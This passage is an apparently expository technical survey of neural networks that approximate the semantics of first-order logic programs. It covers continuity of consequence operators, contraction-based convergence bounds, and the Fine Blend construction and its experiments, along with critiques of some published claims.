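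The result is worse for the path rule when the language has infinitely many ground terms. For fixed a and c, infinitely many choices of Y give separate pairs edge(a,Y), path(Y,c), and each pair is true with probability ¼. With probability 1 at least one pair is true, so T_P almost surely derives path(a,c) for all a and c. A network that marks every two points as connected is then correct for almost every interpretation, although it is wrong for every finite graph.

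For every logic program P, T_P agrees almost everywhere with some continuous operator when coin flips decide the truth values of the atoms. To see this, we fix an atom A, drop the contradictory bodies of clauses with head A, and choose as many of the remaining bodies as possible so that no two share an atom.

- If infinitely many can be chosen, then almost surely one of them is true, because a finite program has a longest body and each body's probability stays above a fixed bound. A is then almost always derived.
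- If only finitely many can be chosen, every other non-empty body shares an atom with one of them. For each assignment of truth values to these finitely many atoms, the bodies that survive become shorter, and the argument repeats with the shorter bodies.

Because the clause bodies have bounded length, the process ends after finitely many rounds except on a set of probability zero, so outside that set, whether T_P derives A depends on finitely many atoms. Funahashi's theorem therefore applies to approximation under the coin-flip measure, but only because the cases in which an unbounded search finds nothing have probability zero.

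The theorem is more informative under other measures. Hornik and colleagues interpret μ as the relative frequency of input patterns, and their result holds for every μ. Suppose that q(sⁿ(0)) is true with probability 2^(−n−1), independently for each n. Then almost every interpretation contains only finitely many q-atoms, and with probability about 0.29 it contains none. A network that always answers "p" is wrong 29% of the time. A network that checks the first twenty q-atoms still errs on inputs such as {q(s²⁰(0))}, but less than once in a million cases. A user who knows which interpretations are likely to come up can therefore get a useful guarantee, but this knowledge has to come from outside the program.

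At the other extreme, μ can be concentrated on finitely many points. Hornik and colleagues show that n hidden units are enough to reproduce any function exactly at n given points, provided that φ reaches 0 and 1. A network can therefore compute any program's consequence operator exactly on any finite list of interpretations, but this gives no guarantee for other interpretations.

Hitzler and Seda try to strengthen their result for interpretations that are finite or cofinite (all but finitely many atoms are true). The codes of these interpretations lie at the edges of the gaps in C. Hitzler and Seda extend f_P across each gap by a straight line, so its values just inside a gap are close to its value at the edge. Since a gap has positive length, a network that is accurate on most of the interval must be accurate at some point in the gap close to the edge. They conclude that for every finite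 or cofinite I and every ε, there are a network f and a number x within ε of ι(I) such that f(x) is within ε of ι(T_P(I)).

The number x need not encode any interpretation, and the conclusion does not bound the network's error at ι(I). The conclusion is also trivially true as stated, because the network may depend on I. For any I, a network that always outputs ι(T_P(I)) satisfies it with x = ι(I). The theorem of Hornik and colleagues about n given points is stronger, since it gives one network for all n points, with exact values at the codes themselves. Bader and colleagues left open whether the measurability of semantic operators can help combine networks with logic.

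### Three truth values and stable models

Hitzler and colleagues prove their continuity theorem for any finite number of truth values. The most familiar case has three values: true, false and undefined. The operator Φ_P, which Fitting introduced in 1985, makes an atom true if at least one of its rule bodies is true, false if all of them are false, and undefined otherwise. Encoding the three values as the digits 0, 1 and 2 in base 4 again maps the interpretations to the points of a Cantor set. Φ_P is local, so it is continuous exactly when it is locally finite. Covered programs meet this condition, as before.

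In three-valued logic, an atom that Φ_P makes true needs only one true body, but for an atom that comes out undefined, a finite part of the interpretation must ensure that no body becomes true and that not all become false. Φ_P can also fail to be order-continuous, even for definite programs, if we order interpretations by inclusion of their true and false atoms. For p ← q(X), let Iₙ make q(0), …, q(sⁿ(0)) false and leave everything else undefined. Then p is undefined after one step from each Iₙ, but false after one step from their union. So this program fails both tests in three-valued logic.

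A different kind of discontinuity arises when truth values can be any number from 0 to 1. *Differentiable Horn Programs* (2026) covers definite programs over finitely many atoms, for which T_P is trivially continuous on ordinary interpretations. On graded truth values, however, the operator jumps because a rule's body is still treated as either holding or not. A smooth replacement removes the jump but introduces an approximation error, which a sharpness parameter controls.

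For stable models the relevant operator is GL_P, which maps I to the least model of the program left after evaluating all negated atoms in I. GL_P is not local, because whether it derives A can depend on atoms that occur in no rule for A. But by Wendt's theorem, GL_P equals the consequence operator of the unfolded program fix(P), whose rule bodies contain only negated atoms. Hitzler uses this to extend the results above to GL_P. Since fix(P) has countably many ground rules, GL_P is measurable, and networks can approximate it in the sense of Hornik and colleagues. If GL_P is continuous, networks can approximate it uniformly.

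Hitzler also concludes that GL_P is continuous for every covered program, and the book repeats the claim, but it is false. Consider

q(X) ← q(s(X)).
q(X) ← ¬r(X).

The program is covered, but fix(P) contains the rule q(0) ← ¬r(sᵐ(0)) for every m, so q(0) holds if r is false for at least one number. Let I contain all the r-atoms, and let I_k be I without r(sᵏ(0)). The I_k converge to I. GL_P(I_k) contains q(0) for every k, but GL_P(I) is empty, so GL_P is not continuous at I.

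The claim follows from a mistaken continuity criterion for GL_P. Under this criterion, a finite set of true atoms may refute some rules for A, and the others count as refuted if they contain a plain atom that GL_P does not derive. For q(0) and the interpretation I, the atom r(0) refutes the rule with the negation, and the other rule contains q(s(0)), which GL_P does not derive from I. But GL_P does not derive q(s(0)) only because r(s(0)) is true and q(s(s(0))) is not derived either. The same holds for each later q-atom, so the complete refutation uses every r-atom.

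T_P and GL_P are both continuous if each atom depends, directly or through a chain of rules, on only finitely many others. The value of an atom A in GL_P(I) then depends only on the values of those atoms in I. Acyclic programs with an injective level mapping meet this condition, since only finitely many atoms lie below any level. Both operators are therefore continuous for the even/odd program.

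## When repeated application converges

A network that approximates one step of inference may not approximate the program's fixed point. Each output becomes the next input, so errors carry over from one round to the next, and the program determines whether they grow or shrink.

It grows for the rule p(X) ← p(s(X)). With |p(sⁿ(0))| = n + 1, each step drops the first digit of the code and moves the others one place to the left. The program is covered, so T_P is continuous, and the empty set is a fixed point. In base 4, f_P(x) = 4x for every code x in which p(0) is false. Suppose the core of a recurrent network computes this function but always returns one millionth too much. If it starts from 0, its state after n rounds is

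(4ⁿ − 1)/3 · 10⁻⁶,

which is about 0.022 after eight rounds and 0.087 after nine. The nearest code is then 1/12, which makes every atom except p(0) true, while T_P is still at the empty set. A core that is a million times more accurate reaches the same wrong interpretation ten rounds later.

### Banach's theorem

A function f on a space with distance d is a contraction if some number λ < 1 satisfies

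d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ λ · d(x, y) for all x and y.

The space is complete if it contains a limit for every sequence whose members eventually stay as close to each other as desired. By Banach's theorem, a contraction f on a non-empty complete space has exactly one fixed point, and the sequence x, f(x), f(f(x)), … converges to it for every starting point x.

The proof follows the distances between successive members of the sequence. The first distance is d(x, f(x)), the next is at most λ times as large, and so on. From the n-th member on, all the remaining distances together add up to at most

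λⁿ/(1 − λ) · d(x, f(x)).

This sum goes to 0, so the sequence has a limit x*. Since f is continuous, f(x*) is the limit of the same sequence without its first member, and that limit is also x*. If y* were a second fixed point, then d(x*, y*) = d(f(x*), f(y*)) ≤ λ · d(x*, y*), so the distance must be 0. The sum also bounds the distance from the n-th member to the fixed point.

A single factor λ < 1 has to work for all pairs of points. The function x + 1/x on the numbers from 1 upwards brings any two points closer together, but the factor approaches 1 for large x, and the function has no fixed point.

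### Acyclic programs are contractions

Fitting (1993), in *Metric Methods*, recommends Banach's theorem in place of the monotonicity argument, which fails for many programs with negation. He uses the level metric, in which the distance between two interpretations halves with each further level on which they agree. The space of interpretations is complete in this metric because, for every n, the members of a Cauchy sequence eventually agree on all atoms up to level n, and these final truth values make up the limit. Different atoms may have the same level.

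Let P be acyclic, and let I and J first disagree on level n. If an atom A has level n or lower, every atom in the body of a rule for A has a level below n, where I and J agree. T_P(I) and T_P(J) therefore agree on A. Their first disagreement is on level n + 1 or higher, so

d(T_P(I), T_P(J)) ≤ ½ · d(I, J).

By Banach's theorem, an acyclic program has exactly one supported model, and iterating T_P from any interpretation converges to it. This model is also stable, because each atom in it is supported by atoms of lower levels, so the support cannot be circular. Hitzler and colleagues point out that the proof uses only the fact that the new value of an atom A is determined by the atoms in the bodies of A's rules. It therefore works for operators with any finite number of truth values, including the three-valued Φ_P.

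Fitting's main example shows that the method reaches beyond acyclic programs. In a game where a player who cannot move loses, the rule

win(X) ← move(X,Y) ∧ ¬win(Y)

defines the winning positions, and a list of facts gives the legal moves. The program is not acyclic, because the instance win(a) ← move(a,a) ∧ ¬win(a) would put win(a) above itself, even if the game has no move from a to a. But one application of T_P makes the move-atoms match the list, and they never change again. Fitting therefore compares only interpretations with the correct move-atoms, and takes the length of the longest game from position p as the level of win(p). If no game can return to an earlier position, T_P halves distances between these interpretations. The exact network for the game then settles from every start, after at most h + 2 rounds if the longest game has h moves.

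The method can also prove convergence for only part of a program. Fitting combines the rules even(0) and even(s(X)) ← ¬even(X) with any(X) ← any(X), which has infinitely many supported models. He assigns levels only to the even-atoms and ignores the others when he measures distance. The even-atoms converge to their correct values from every initial interpretation, while each any-atom keeps its initial value. In a network that encodes the two predicates in separate coordinates, errors that accumulate in the any-coordinate need not affect the even-coordinate.

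### From interpretations to real numbers

A network's errors are errors in real numbers, so the level metric alone cannot control them. The function f_P has to be a contraction too. Suppose that P is acyclic with an injective level mapping, and that I and J, with codes x and y, first disagree on level n. The lower bound on the distance between two codes gives

|x − y| ≥ (b − 2)/(b − 1) · b^(−n).

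T_P(I) and T_P(J) agree on all levels up to n, so the upper bound gives

|f_P(x) − f_P(y)| ≤ b/(b − 1) · b^(−n−1) = b^(−n)/(b − 1).

Dividing the second bound by the first yields

|f_P(x) − f_P(y)| ≤ 1/(b − 2) · |x − y|.

The function f_P is therefore a contraction if b > 3. No smaller factor holds for all acyclic programs, because the program p(s(X)) ← p(0) attains this factor in every base. In base 3 the factor is 1, so Banach's theorem does not apply. For the even/odd program in base 4, the smallest possible factor is 0.45, so its codes converge to 13/51 ≈ 0.2549 from every starting point.

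Hölldobler, Kalinke and Störr combined this contraction with Funahashi's theorem in 1999. Their theorem, as Bader and colleagues restate it, applies to programs that are acyclic with an injective level mapping. For each such program and any desired accuracy, there is a recurrent network with a feed-forward core that approximates the program's only supported model. The core approximates f_P, and the recurrent loop iterates it. The proof shows that a network exists but does not construct one.

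When a language has infinitely many ground terms, a program is acyclic with respect to an injective level mapping exactly when it is both acyclic and covered. If a rule had a variable only in its body, infinitely many body atoms would need different levels below that of a single head, but only finitely many are available. Conversely, in a covered program each atom depends directly on finitely many others. If the program is also acyclic, the chains of dependencies from each atom have limited length, so each atom depends on finitely many atoms in total. The atoms can then be listed so that each comes after everything it depends on, and their positions in the list give an injective level mapping.

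### How far the network strays

Hitzler and colleagues derive a bound on the error after any number of rounds. Let F be a continuous function on an interval that agrees with f_P on the codes, and let λ be a Lipschitz constant of F. Suppose the core computes a function f that differs from F by at most ε. If eₙ is the difference between the network's state and the exact value after n rounds, then

eₙ₊₁ = |f(fⁿ(x)) − F(Fⁿ(x))| ≤ |f(fⁿ(x)) − F(fⁿ(x))| + |F(fⁿ(x)) − F(Fⁿ(x))| ≤ ε + λeₙ.

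Starting from e₀ = 0, this adds up to

eₙ ≤ ε(1 + λ + … + λⁿ⁻¹) = ε(1 − λⁿ)/(1 − λ).

For λ = 1 the sum is nε. For λ > 1 it grows exponentially, and the network for p(X) ← p(s(X)), with λ = 4, reaches the bound in each of its first nine rounds. For λ < 1 the sum never exceeds ε/(1 − λ).

F is needed because a network's outputs usually fall into the gaps between the codes, where f_P is undefined. Hitzler and colleagues find it difficult to guarantee that F is a contraction. For the programs in the 1999 theorem, however, F is a contraction if it connects the values of f_P across each gap with a straight line and stays constant beyond the smallest and largest codes. The slope of each line is set by the values of f_P at its endpoints, so F has the same contraction factor as f_P, 1/(b − 2). The core should also be accurate slightly beyond the codes, since an error can push a state below 0.

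The table below shows the even/odd program in base 4, with a core that always returns F(x) + 0.001. The bound uses λ = ½.

| Round | Exact code | Network state | Difference | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.316667 | 0.317667 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 0.270833 | 0.271579 | 0.0007 | 0.0015 |
| 3 | 0.251042 | 0.252377 | 0.0013 | 0.0018 |
| 4 | 0.253906 | 0.255455 | 0.0015 | 0.0019 |
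| 5 | 0.255143 | 0.255837 | 0.0007 | 0.0019 |
| 6 | 0.254964 | 0.255665 | 0.0007 | 0.0020 |

The network settles at about 0.25572, which is 0.0008 above 13/51. Rounding this value to the nearest code gives the correct truth values for the first five atoms but wrongly makes o(2) true. The bound alone guarantees correct truth values for only the first three atoms.

In general, a network recovers the first k atoms of the supported model if ε/(1 − λ) is less than half the smallest distance between codes that disagree on one of them. With λ = 1/(b − 2), the condition is

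ε < (b − 3)/(2(b − 1)) · b^(−k).

In base 4 the right-hand side is 4^(−k)/6, so with ten atoms the error must be below about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. A larger base makes the iteration converge faster but leaves less room for each digit, and for two or more atoms no base allows a larger error than base 4.

The bound does not imply that the network converges. Funahashi's theorem bounds the error in the values of f but not in its slopes, so f need not be a contraction. Since f is continuous and maps the interval of radius ε/(1 − λ) around the true fixed point into itself, it has at least one fixed point there. But if f drops steeply at that point, the state can alternate forever between two values on either side of it. If ε is small enough, a user who reads only the first k atoms will not notice the alternation.

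### A missing Lipschitz constant

Hitzler and colleagues state their bound for every program with a continuous operator. To obtain λ, they argue that F is Lipschitz continuous because it is continuous on a compact interval, but the second property does not imply the first. For example, the square root is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, but its slope between 0 and x is 1/√x, which grows without limit as x approaches 0.

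Consequence operators can fail in the same way. Howard Blair's program p(X) ← p(g(X,X)) has a continuous operator, but a Lipschitz constant L would require p(g(t,t)) to be at most log_b L levels above p(t) for every term t. No injective numbering of the atoms satisfies this bound.

The stretching can be enormous. Suppose the language has one constant and no function symbol besides g, and the numbering lists terms with fewer g's first. There are 5 terms with three g's, and their atoms occupy levels 5 to 9. If t is one of these terms, g(t,t) has seven g's, so p(g(t,t)) lies somewhere between levels 198 and 626. In base 4, changing the truth value of p(g(t,t)) changes the input by at most 4⁻¹⁹⁸ but the output by at least 4⁻⁹.

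Part of the result holds without a Lipschitz constant. A continuous function on a compact interval is uniformly continuous, so for each output tolerance, one input tolerance works everywhere on the interval. Given n rounds and a final tolerance δ, one can therefore work backwards from the last round to find how accurate each state has to be. A single core can meet all n requirements because there are finitely many. So for every continuous operator, every n and every δ, some network stays within δ of the exact values for n rounds.

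This also repairs a corollary of Hitzler and colleagues, which states that if the iterates of T_P from I converge to a fixed point M, then for every δ some network comes within δ of ι(M) after some number of rounds. As stated, the corollary is trivial, since a network that always outputs ι(M) satisfies it. It becomes informative if the core must also approximate F, and it then holds for every continuous operator because one can choose the number of rounds first and then the core. Even then, the network may not stay near ι(M) afterwards. For example, the network for p(X) ← p(s(X)) starts at a fixed point, remains close to it for eight rounds and then moves away.

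The network stays near the fixed point if F converges to it at a speed that does not depend on the start. Suppose that N applications of F bring every number in the interval within δ/2 of the fixed point, and that the core is accurate enough to stay within δ/2 of the iterates of F for N rounds from any shared start. From round N on, the current state is the result of N rounds from an earlier state, so it is within δ of the fixed point. This argument does not use a Lipschitz constant.

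Later work handles the hypothesis more carefully, although not always completely. Bader and Hitzler assume that f_P is Lipschitz continuous, note that uniform continuity is strictly weaker, and cite Blair's program. They give the Lipschitz constant 1/(b − 2) for acyclic programs with injective level mappings. Bader and colleagues use such programs in their constructions, but their main existence theorem requires only that the program is acyclic. The rule p ← q(X) is a counterexample to the theorem, since it is acyclic but its operator is discontinuous.

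### The price of acyclicity

In the study of Prolog, acyclic programs are called recurrent programs. A Prolog interpreter answers a query by replacing an atom with the body of a matching rule, and a selection rule determines which atom comes next. Prolog always takes the leftmost one. Marc Bezem proved that a definite program is recurrent exactly when every query without variables terminates under every selection rule. Apt and Pedreschi use this result to classify everyday programs in *Modular Termination Proofs for Logic and Pure PROLOG Programs*. The usual programs for list membership, subsets, joining two lists and adding two numbers are recurrent. They are also covered, so the 1999 theorem applies to them.

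The simplest program for reversing a list is not recurrent. Its main rule is

reverse([X|Xs],Ys) ← reverse(Xs,Zs) ∧ app(Zs,[X],Ys),

where [X|Xs] is the list with first element X and remaining elements Xs, and app joins two lists. The variable Zs, the reversed rest of the list, does not occur in the head. Apt and Pedreschi (1993), in *Reasoning about Termination of Pure Prolog Programs*, identify such variables as the usual obstacle and name sorting, permutation and graph-searching programs among those affected. Sometimes a programmer can avoid the problem by storing the intermediate result in an extra argument. The rules rev([],Ys,Ys) and rev([X|Xs],As,Ys) ← rev(Xs,[X|As],Ys) also reverse a list, and they are covered and acyclic.

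Reachability in a graph is harder to rescue. The standard program is

path(X,Y) ← edge(X,Y).
path(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z) ∧ path(Z,Y).

Setting Z = X in the second rule gives the instance path(a,c) ← edge(a,a) ∧ path(a,c). The head occurs in its own body, so the program is not acyclic, whatever the graph. The program is definite, however, so the exact network for a finite graph always reaches the right answer from the empty set. If the graph has no directed cycle, the network reaches the right answer from every start, for the same reason as in Fitting's games. Suppose instead that the graph has edges from a to b and from b to a, but no edge to c. If path(a,c) and path(b,c) both start true, each derives the other at every step, so both stay true. If only one starts true, they alternate, with one true at each step.

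Apt and Pedreschi define a wider class, the acceptable programs, that takes Prolog's left-to-right order into account. A definite program is acceptable if it has a level mapping and a model such that, in every ground rule, the head has a higher level than each body atom up to and including the first one that is false in the model. Prolog would never reach the later atoms, so their levels do not matter. The path program on a graph without directed cycles is acceptable because edge(a,a) is false and comes first. With a further condition on negated atoms, the definition extends to normal programs. Fitting proves that the consequence operator of every acceptable program is a contraction in a suitable metric, so repeated application still converges to a single fixed point from every start. Hölldobler and Kalinke (1997) studied this class in *Recurrent Neural Networks to Approximate the Semantics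 of Acceptable Logic Programs*, two years before the theorem on acyclic programs.

Contraction in Fitting's metric does not make an operator continuous in the atomic topology, however. His third example is an acceptable program that handles graphs with cycles by keeping a list of visited nodes:

reach(X,Y,E,V) ← member([X,Y],E).
reach(X,Y,E,V) ← member([X,Z],E) ∧ ¬member(Z,V) ∧ reach(Z,Y,E,[Z|V]).

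E is the list of edges and V is the list of visited nodes. Two more rules define member. The level of a reach-atom is |E| + |V| + 2m + 1, where |E| and |V| are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of edge targets in E that are missing from V. Each move increases |V| by one and reduces m by one, so the level falls by one.

Repeatedly applying the program's operator T_P converges from every starting interpretation, but no network with continuous units can approximate T_P uniformly, because T_P is discontinuous. Let t₁, t₂, … be different terms, and let Iₖ contain only member([a,tₖ],e) and reach(tₖ,c,e,[tₖ|v]). T_P derives reach(a,c,e,v) from every Iₖ. The Iₖ converge to the empty set, but T_P does not derive reach(a,c,e,v) from the empty set.

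For one fixed graph, a programmer can restore both conditions by writing the edges into the rules and counting steps. The program consists of the fact path(X,X,0) and, for each edge from a to b, the rule

path(a,Y,s(N)) ← path(b,Y,N).

The program is covered, and it is acyclic even if the graph has cycles, because the counter decreases from head to body. The 1999 theorem therefore applies. The atom path(a,c,sⁿ(0)) is true if some route of exactly n edges leads from a to c, and in a graph with m nodes it is enough to check n below m. But a new graph requires a new program and therefore a new network, whereas the original rules work for any list of edges.

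## Building finite networks for programs with infinitely many atoms

Hölldobler, Kalinke and Störr proved in 1999 that an approximating network exists, but their proof does not give its weights. Witzel (2005), in *Integrating First-Order Logic Programs And Connectionist Systems*, gave a method for computing them from the program. He developed it into a trainable system in his master's thesis of January 2006, and Bader and colleagues presented that system in publications of 2007 and 2008. The method first replaces the program with a finite one, then builds a network that computes the finite program's function on real numbers.

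### Cutting the program at a level

Choose a level n and keep only the ground rules whose heads have level n or lower. If the program is covered and the level mapping is injective, finitely many rules remain. The operator of the cut program agrees with T_P on the first n atoms and makes all other atoms false. Cutting therefore sets the output digits after place n to 0, which lowers the output by at most

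1/((b − 1)·bⁿ).

Bader, Hitzler and colleagues, in *A Fully Connectionist Model Generator for Covered First-Order Logic Programs*, solve this for n, so that a user can start from the error ε that they are willing to accept:

n = ⌈−ln((b − 1)ε) / ln b⌉.

In base 4, an error of 0.001 requires n = 5.

The even/odd program, cut at level 3, consists of three ground rules:

e(0).
o(0) ← ¬e(0).
e(1) ← o(0).

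Their bodies mention only e(0) and o(0), so the output depends only on the first two digits of the input. After two rounds of removing gaps, the Cantor set lies in four intervals of length 1/48, and the cut function is constant on each of them:

| e(0), o(0) in the input | Interval | Output atoms | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| false, false | 0 to 1/48 | e(0), o(0) | 20/64 |
| false, true | 3/48 to 4/48 | e(0), o(0), e(1) | 21/64 |
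| true, false | 12/48 to 13/48 | e(0) | 16/64 |
| true, true | 15/48 to 16/48 | e(0), e(1) | 17/64 |

Starting from 0, repeated application gives 20/64, 17/64 and then 16/64, after which the value stops changing. This final value is the code of {e(0)}, which agrees with the full model on the first three atoms and has a code 0.005 lower.

For acyclic programs, iterating the function adds no error beyond that of the cut. Every body atom has a lower level than its head, so the cut program never uses an atom that it does not compute. For other covered programs, Witzel shows how to choose the cut for a given number of rounds. With the rule p(X) ← p(s(X)), each step needs one more digit of input than it produces as output, so getting the first l atoms after k rounds requires a cut at level l + k − 1, and no single cut works for all k.

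### Steps, sigmoids and bumps

The four constant pieces have three jumps between them. Put each jump in the middle of its gap, with [ ] again equal to 1 or 0:

f(x) = 20/64 + 1/64·[x ≥ 1/24] − 5/64·[x ≥ 1/6] + 1/64·[x ≥ 7/24].

Three threshold units and a constant compute this exactly. The function's values inside the gaps do not matter for a single step, because no interpretation has its code there.

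To make the network differentiable, Witzel replaces each bracket [x ≥ m] by a sigmoid σ(β(x − m)). The error is largest at the ends of the neighbouring intervals. If a jump has height h and the nearest interval is a distance r away, the error stays below δ when

β > ln(|h|/δ − 1)/r.

With δ = 0.001, the two small jumps need β = 129, while the large one needs only β = 53 because it sits in a wide gap. Starting from 0, this network goes through 0.3126, 0.2647 and 0.2509 and settles at about 0.2510, which still gives the right values for e(0), o(0) and e(1). Each additional level makes the narrowest gap a quarter as wide, so the steepest sigmoids must be at least about four times steeper. At n = 13, their β exceeds a hundred million.

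Radial units offer an alternative. A raised-cosine unit with centre m and width w outputs

½(1 + cos(π(x − m)/w)) if |x − m| < w, and 0 otherwise.

Two such bumps, centred on the two ends of an interval of length w, add up to exactly 1 throughout it, so the four pieces need eight units. Because each bump is local, a user can refine the network without changing its existing weights. Raising the cut from 3 to 4 adds the rule o(1) ← ¬e(1), which adds 1/256 to the output wherever the third input digit is 0. Those inputs fill four shorter intervals, so eight new bumps are enough.

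Witzel notes that the local bumps have a slope of exactly 0 outside their range, so back-propagation receives no signal there. Iterating the network can also amplify small errors. The fixed point 1/4 lies at the left end of its interval, where the bump begins to fall. From 0.249 the state drops to 0 within five rounds and needs three more to return to 1/4. If something keeps disturbing the state, the network may never settle. Aiming each output at the middle of its interval would leave more room for error.

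### How many atoms fit into a number

In base 4 each atom takes two bits. Bader and colleagues calculate that 32 bits hold 16 atoms. A double-precision number has 53 significant bits and holds about 26 atoms, enough to cover the numbers 0 to 12 in the even/odd program. Base 3 would fit about 33 atoms, but then f_P need not be a contraction.

The remedy is to split the code over several numbers. If e(sⁿ(0)) is on level n + 1 of the first coordinate and o(sⁿ(0)) is on level n + 1 of the second, two double-precision numbers hold about 52 atoms. A thousand atoms need 39 numbers. With as many numbers as atoms, each number has a single digit, and the encoding is the same as the input layer of the exact translation for finite programs.

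The new mapping puts the head and the body of o(X) ← ¬e(X) on the same level, so the old definition of "acyclic" no longer fits. Witzel relaxes the definition to let a body atom share its head's level if the body atom's coordinate has a lower number. The same programs still qualify, because numbering the coordinates consecutively, level by level, turns any such mapping into an ordinary one.

The sigmoid construction is harder to carry over. Steps parallel to the axes can only add a function of the first coordinate to a function of the second. If four neighbouring blocks have heights h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, going round the square, such steps therefore force h₁ + h₃ = h₂ + h₄. This fails for p ← q ∧ r if q and r are in different coordinates. Slanted steps solve this small case, but Witzel found no pattern that works in general. Funahashi's theorem still guarantees that one hidden layer is enough,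 but a way to find the weights is missing. A second hidden layer makes the construction possible, with one unit per block, but Witzel decided that other kinds of network suited the task better.

### The Fine Blend network

Witzel and Bader's group implemented a system called Fine Blend, so named because it blends this embedding with an existing learning method. Each hidden unit has a position in the input space and an output value. For each input, the network selects one unit and returns its output value.

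In two coordinates, nested squares replace the Cantor set's intervals. The largest square runs from 0 to 1/3 in both directions and contains four smaller squares, one for each combination of truth values of e(0) and o(0). Each of these contains four more, and so on. The construction places one hidden unit at the centre of each square of the chosen level, so there is one unit for every subset of the retained atoms. The smallest useful network retains e(0) and o(0) and has four units. The two units for which e(0) is false return (1/4, 1/4), the code of {e(0), o(0)}, and the other two return (1/4, 0), the code of {e(0)}. From any start, the network reaches (1/4, 0) in at most two rounds. Bader and colleagues call this the network for n = 2. That matches their text, which retains atoms with levels below n, but their pseudocode also retains level n and would produce sixteen units.

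During training, units move and disappear, so the network needs a rule for regions that have lost their own unit. A unit that lies in a square but in none of its smaller squares is a default unit, and it is used for every part of the square that has no unit of its own. Bader and colleagues illustrate this with units at (0.27, 0.03), (0.13, 0.27) and (0.27, 0.13) and the input (0.05, 0.02). The first unit is nearest in ordinary distance, but it is in the lower right square and the input is in the lower left one. The other two are default units of the whole region, and the nearer of them, the third, wins. The published scoring procedure does not quite match this description. It ranks a unit in a different small square above the default units, so it would pick the first unit.

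Training adjusts the network in four ways:

- The winner's output value moves towards the desired output.
- The winner's position moves towards the centre of the smallest square that contains both it and the input. Ordinary methods of this type move it towards the input itself.
- A unit that accumulates too much error gets a helper in one of its smaller squares.
- A unit that contributes little loses "utility" over time, and the system eventually deletes it.

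### The experiments

All the published experiments use the even/odd program. In the first, Bader and colleagues initialised a network with the wrong rules e(s(X)) ← ¬o(X) and o(X) ← e(X), and trained it on random interpretations paired with their correct successors. They set the parameters partly by intuition. The error fell and the number of units grew under a lenient criterion for deleting units, but under a strict one the network shrank and the error grew.

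Bader and colleagues also compared the lenient version with Supervised Growing Neural Gas, a general-purpose method by Bernd Fritzke. Fine Blend takes its idea of adding and deleting units from this method. The two performed similarly at first, but Supervised Growing Neural Gas soon stopped improving. Bader and colleagues concede that their settings for it may have been far from optimal.

To test robustness, they trained a correctly initialised network on 5,000 samples, deleted a random third of its hidden units and continued training. The error rose slightly above the target and soon fell back, and the number of units returned to its earlier level.

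For the last experiment they trained a network from scratch, connected its outputs to its inputs and started it from five random points, which did not have to encode interpretations. In every case the state stopped changing after at most six rounds and was close to the code of the intended model. This happens because the network is winner-take-all, so once a unit's output falls into the region where the same unit wins, the next output is identical.

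These are small tests. The plotted Fine Blend networks stay below 80 hidden units, and 64 units are enough to separate all the subsets of six atoms. The target is also easier than it looks. In two coordinates, with x for the e-atoms and y for the o-atoms, the consequence operator of the even/odd program is

(x, y) → (1/4 + y/4, 1/3 − x).

The fact e(0) contributes 1/4, the rule for e shifts the digits of y by one place, and the rule for o flips every digit of x. Apart from rounding error, two linear units compute this map exactly for all of the infinitely many atoms, and three training samples that do not lie on a line determine their weights. Iterating the map converges because every two steps divide distances by four. A linear baseline would therefore have beaten both methods in the comparison. The experiments show that the training procedure works, but not that it can learn difficult operators.

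### The cut program is already finite

A more basic objection concerns the construction itself. Once the program has been cut at level n, it is a finite program without variables, and the translation of Hölldobler and Kalinke computes its operator exactly with one hidden unit per rule. If the original program is covered and has r rules, the cut one has at most r·n. For the even/odd program, which has one ground rule per atom, the numbers of hidden units are:

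| Atoms retained | Exact translation | Step units, one coordinate | Fine Blend, as constructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 31 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 511 | 1,024 |
| 16 | 16 | 32,767 | 65,536 |
| 26 | 26 | 33,554,431 | 67,108,864 |

The exponential growth comes from treating each combination of truth values as a separate case. The exact translation represents rules instead, and one rule covers a huge number of combinations. Training can remove unneeded units from a Fine Blend network, but only where neighbouring squares have similar outputs. For this program, Bader and Hitzler's recurrent network, which zooms in on the digits, avoids the growth. It uses four hidden units and one round for every two atoms, but it relies on the program's regular pattern.

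Anthony Seda and Máire Lane took the direct route of truncating the program and translating the result into a network. Witzel gave three reasons against this. He wanted differentiable networks of a standard type, he wanted to stay close to the first-order meaning in the hope of extracting rules from the network, and he found it more natural to gain accuracy by enlarging the hidden layer than by enlarging the input and output layers.

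The first reason was weak even then, because Artur d'Avila Garcez and Gerson Zaverucha had already built the propositional networks from sigmoid units. Fine Blend then used winner-take-all selection, which is not differentiable. The third reason describes a real difference, since the input width stays fixed as accuracy grows and the same interface works at every level of precision. But computers store real numbers with limited precision, so the designer has to add coordinates anyway.

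The other possible advantage of a real-valued state is that errors spoil the high levels first, so a damaged network may still get e(0) and o(0) right. This helps if the low-level atoms matter most. The exact network, however, tolerates small disturbances much better. Its input units are unaffected by any change of less than one half, whereas in base 4 a change of 0.001 in a single coordinate can corrupt the fifth atom. Fine Blend handles the loss of hidden units better, since other units take over the lost units' regions. In the exact network for the even/odd program, deleting a hidden unit makes one atom false until training restores the rule. Fine Blend's resilience comes from redundancy, and the exact network could get the same protection from a few copies of each hidden unit.

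### Reading the rules back out

Witzel's second reason, the hope of recovering first-order rules, is the one that would have justified the effort. Bader and colleagues called this problem "still a very open issue". They suggested searching through a set of first-order programs, translating each into a network and choosing the one whose weights are closest to those of the trained network. They acknowledged that it was unclear how to measure this distance. The ordinary distance between weight vectors does not work, because renumbering the hidden units changes the vector but not the function the network computes. They also suggested borrowing from fractal image compression, which looks for the small maps that generate a picture.

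Either method would also face the problem that the cut removes information. The network for n = 3 fits the even/odd program, but it fits the three ground rules equally well, along with infinitely many programs that behave differently from e(2) onwards. A method that returns rules with variables has to generalise beyond what the network computes, so it needs a reason to prefer some programs over others, such as brevity. Inductive logic programming, which looks for general rules that explain given examples, studies this problem. Lehmann's *Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks* describes student work from 2005 that treated extraction as such a problem and tried several existing programs on it, alongside algorithms that extract rules without variables.

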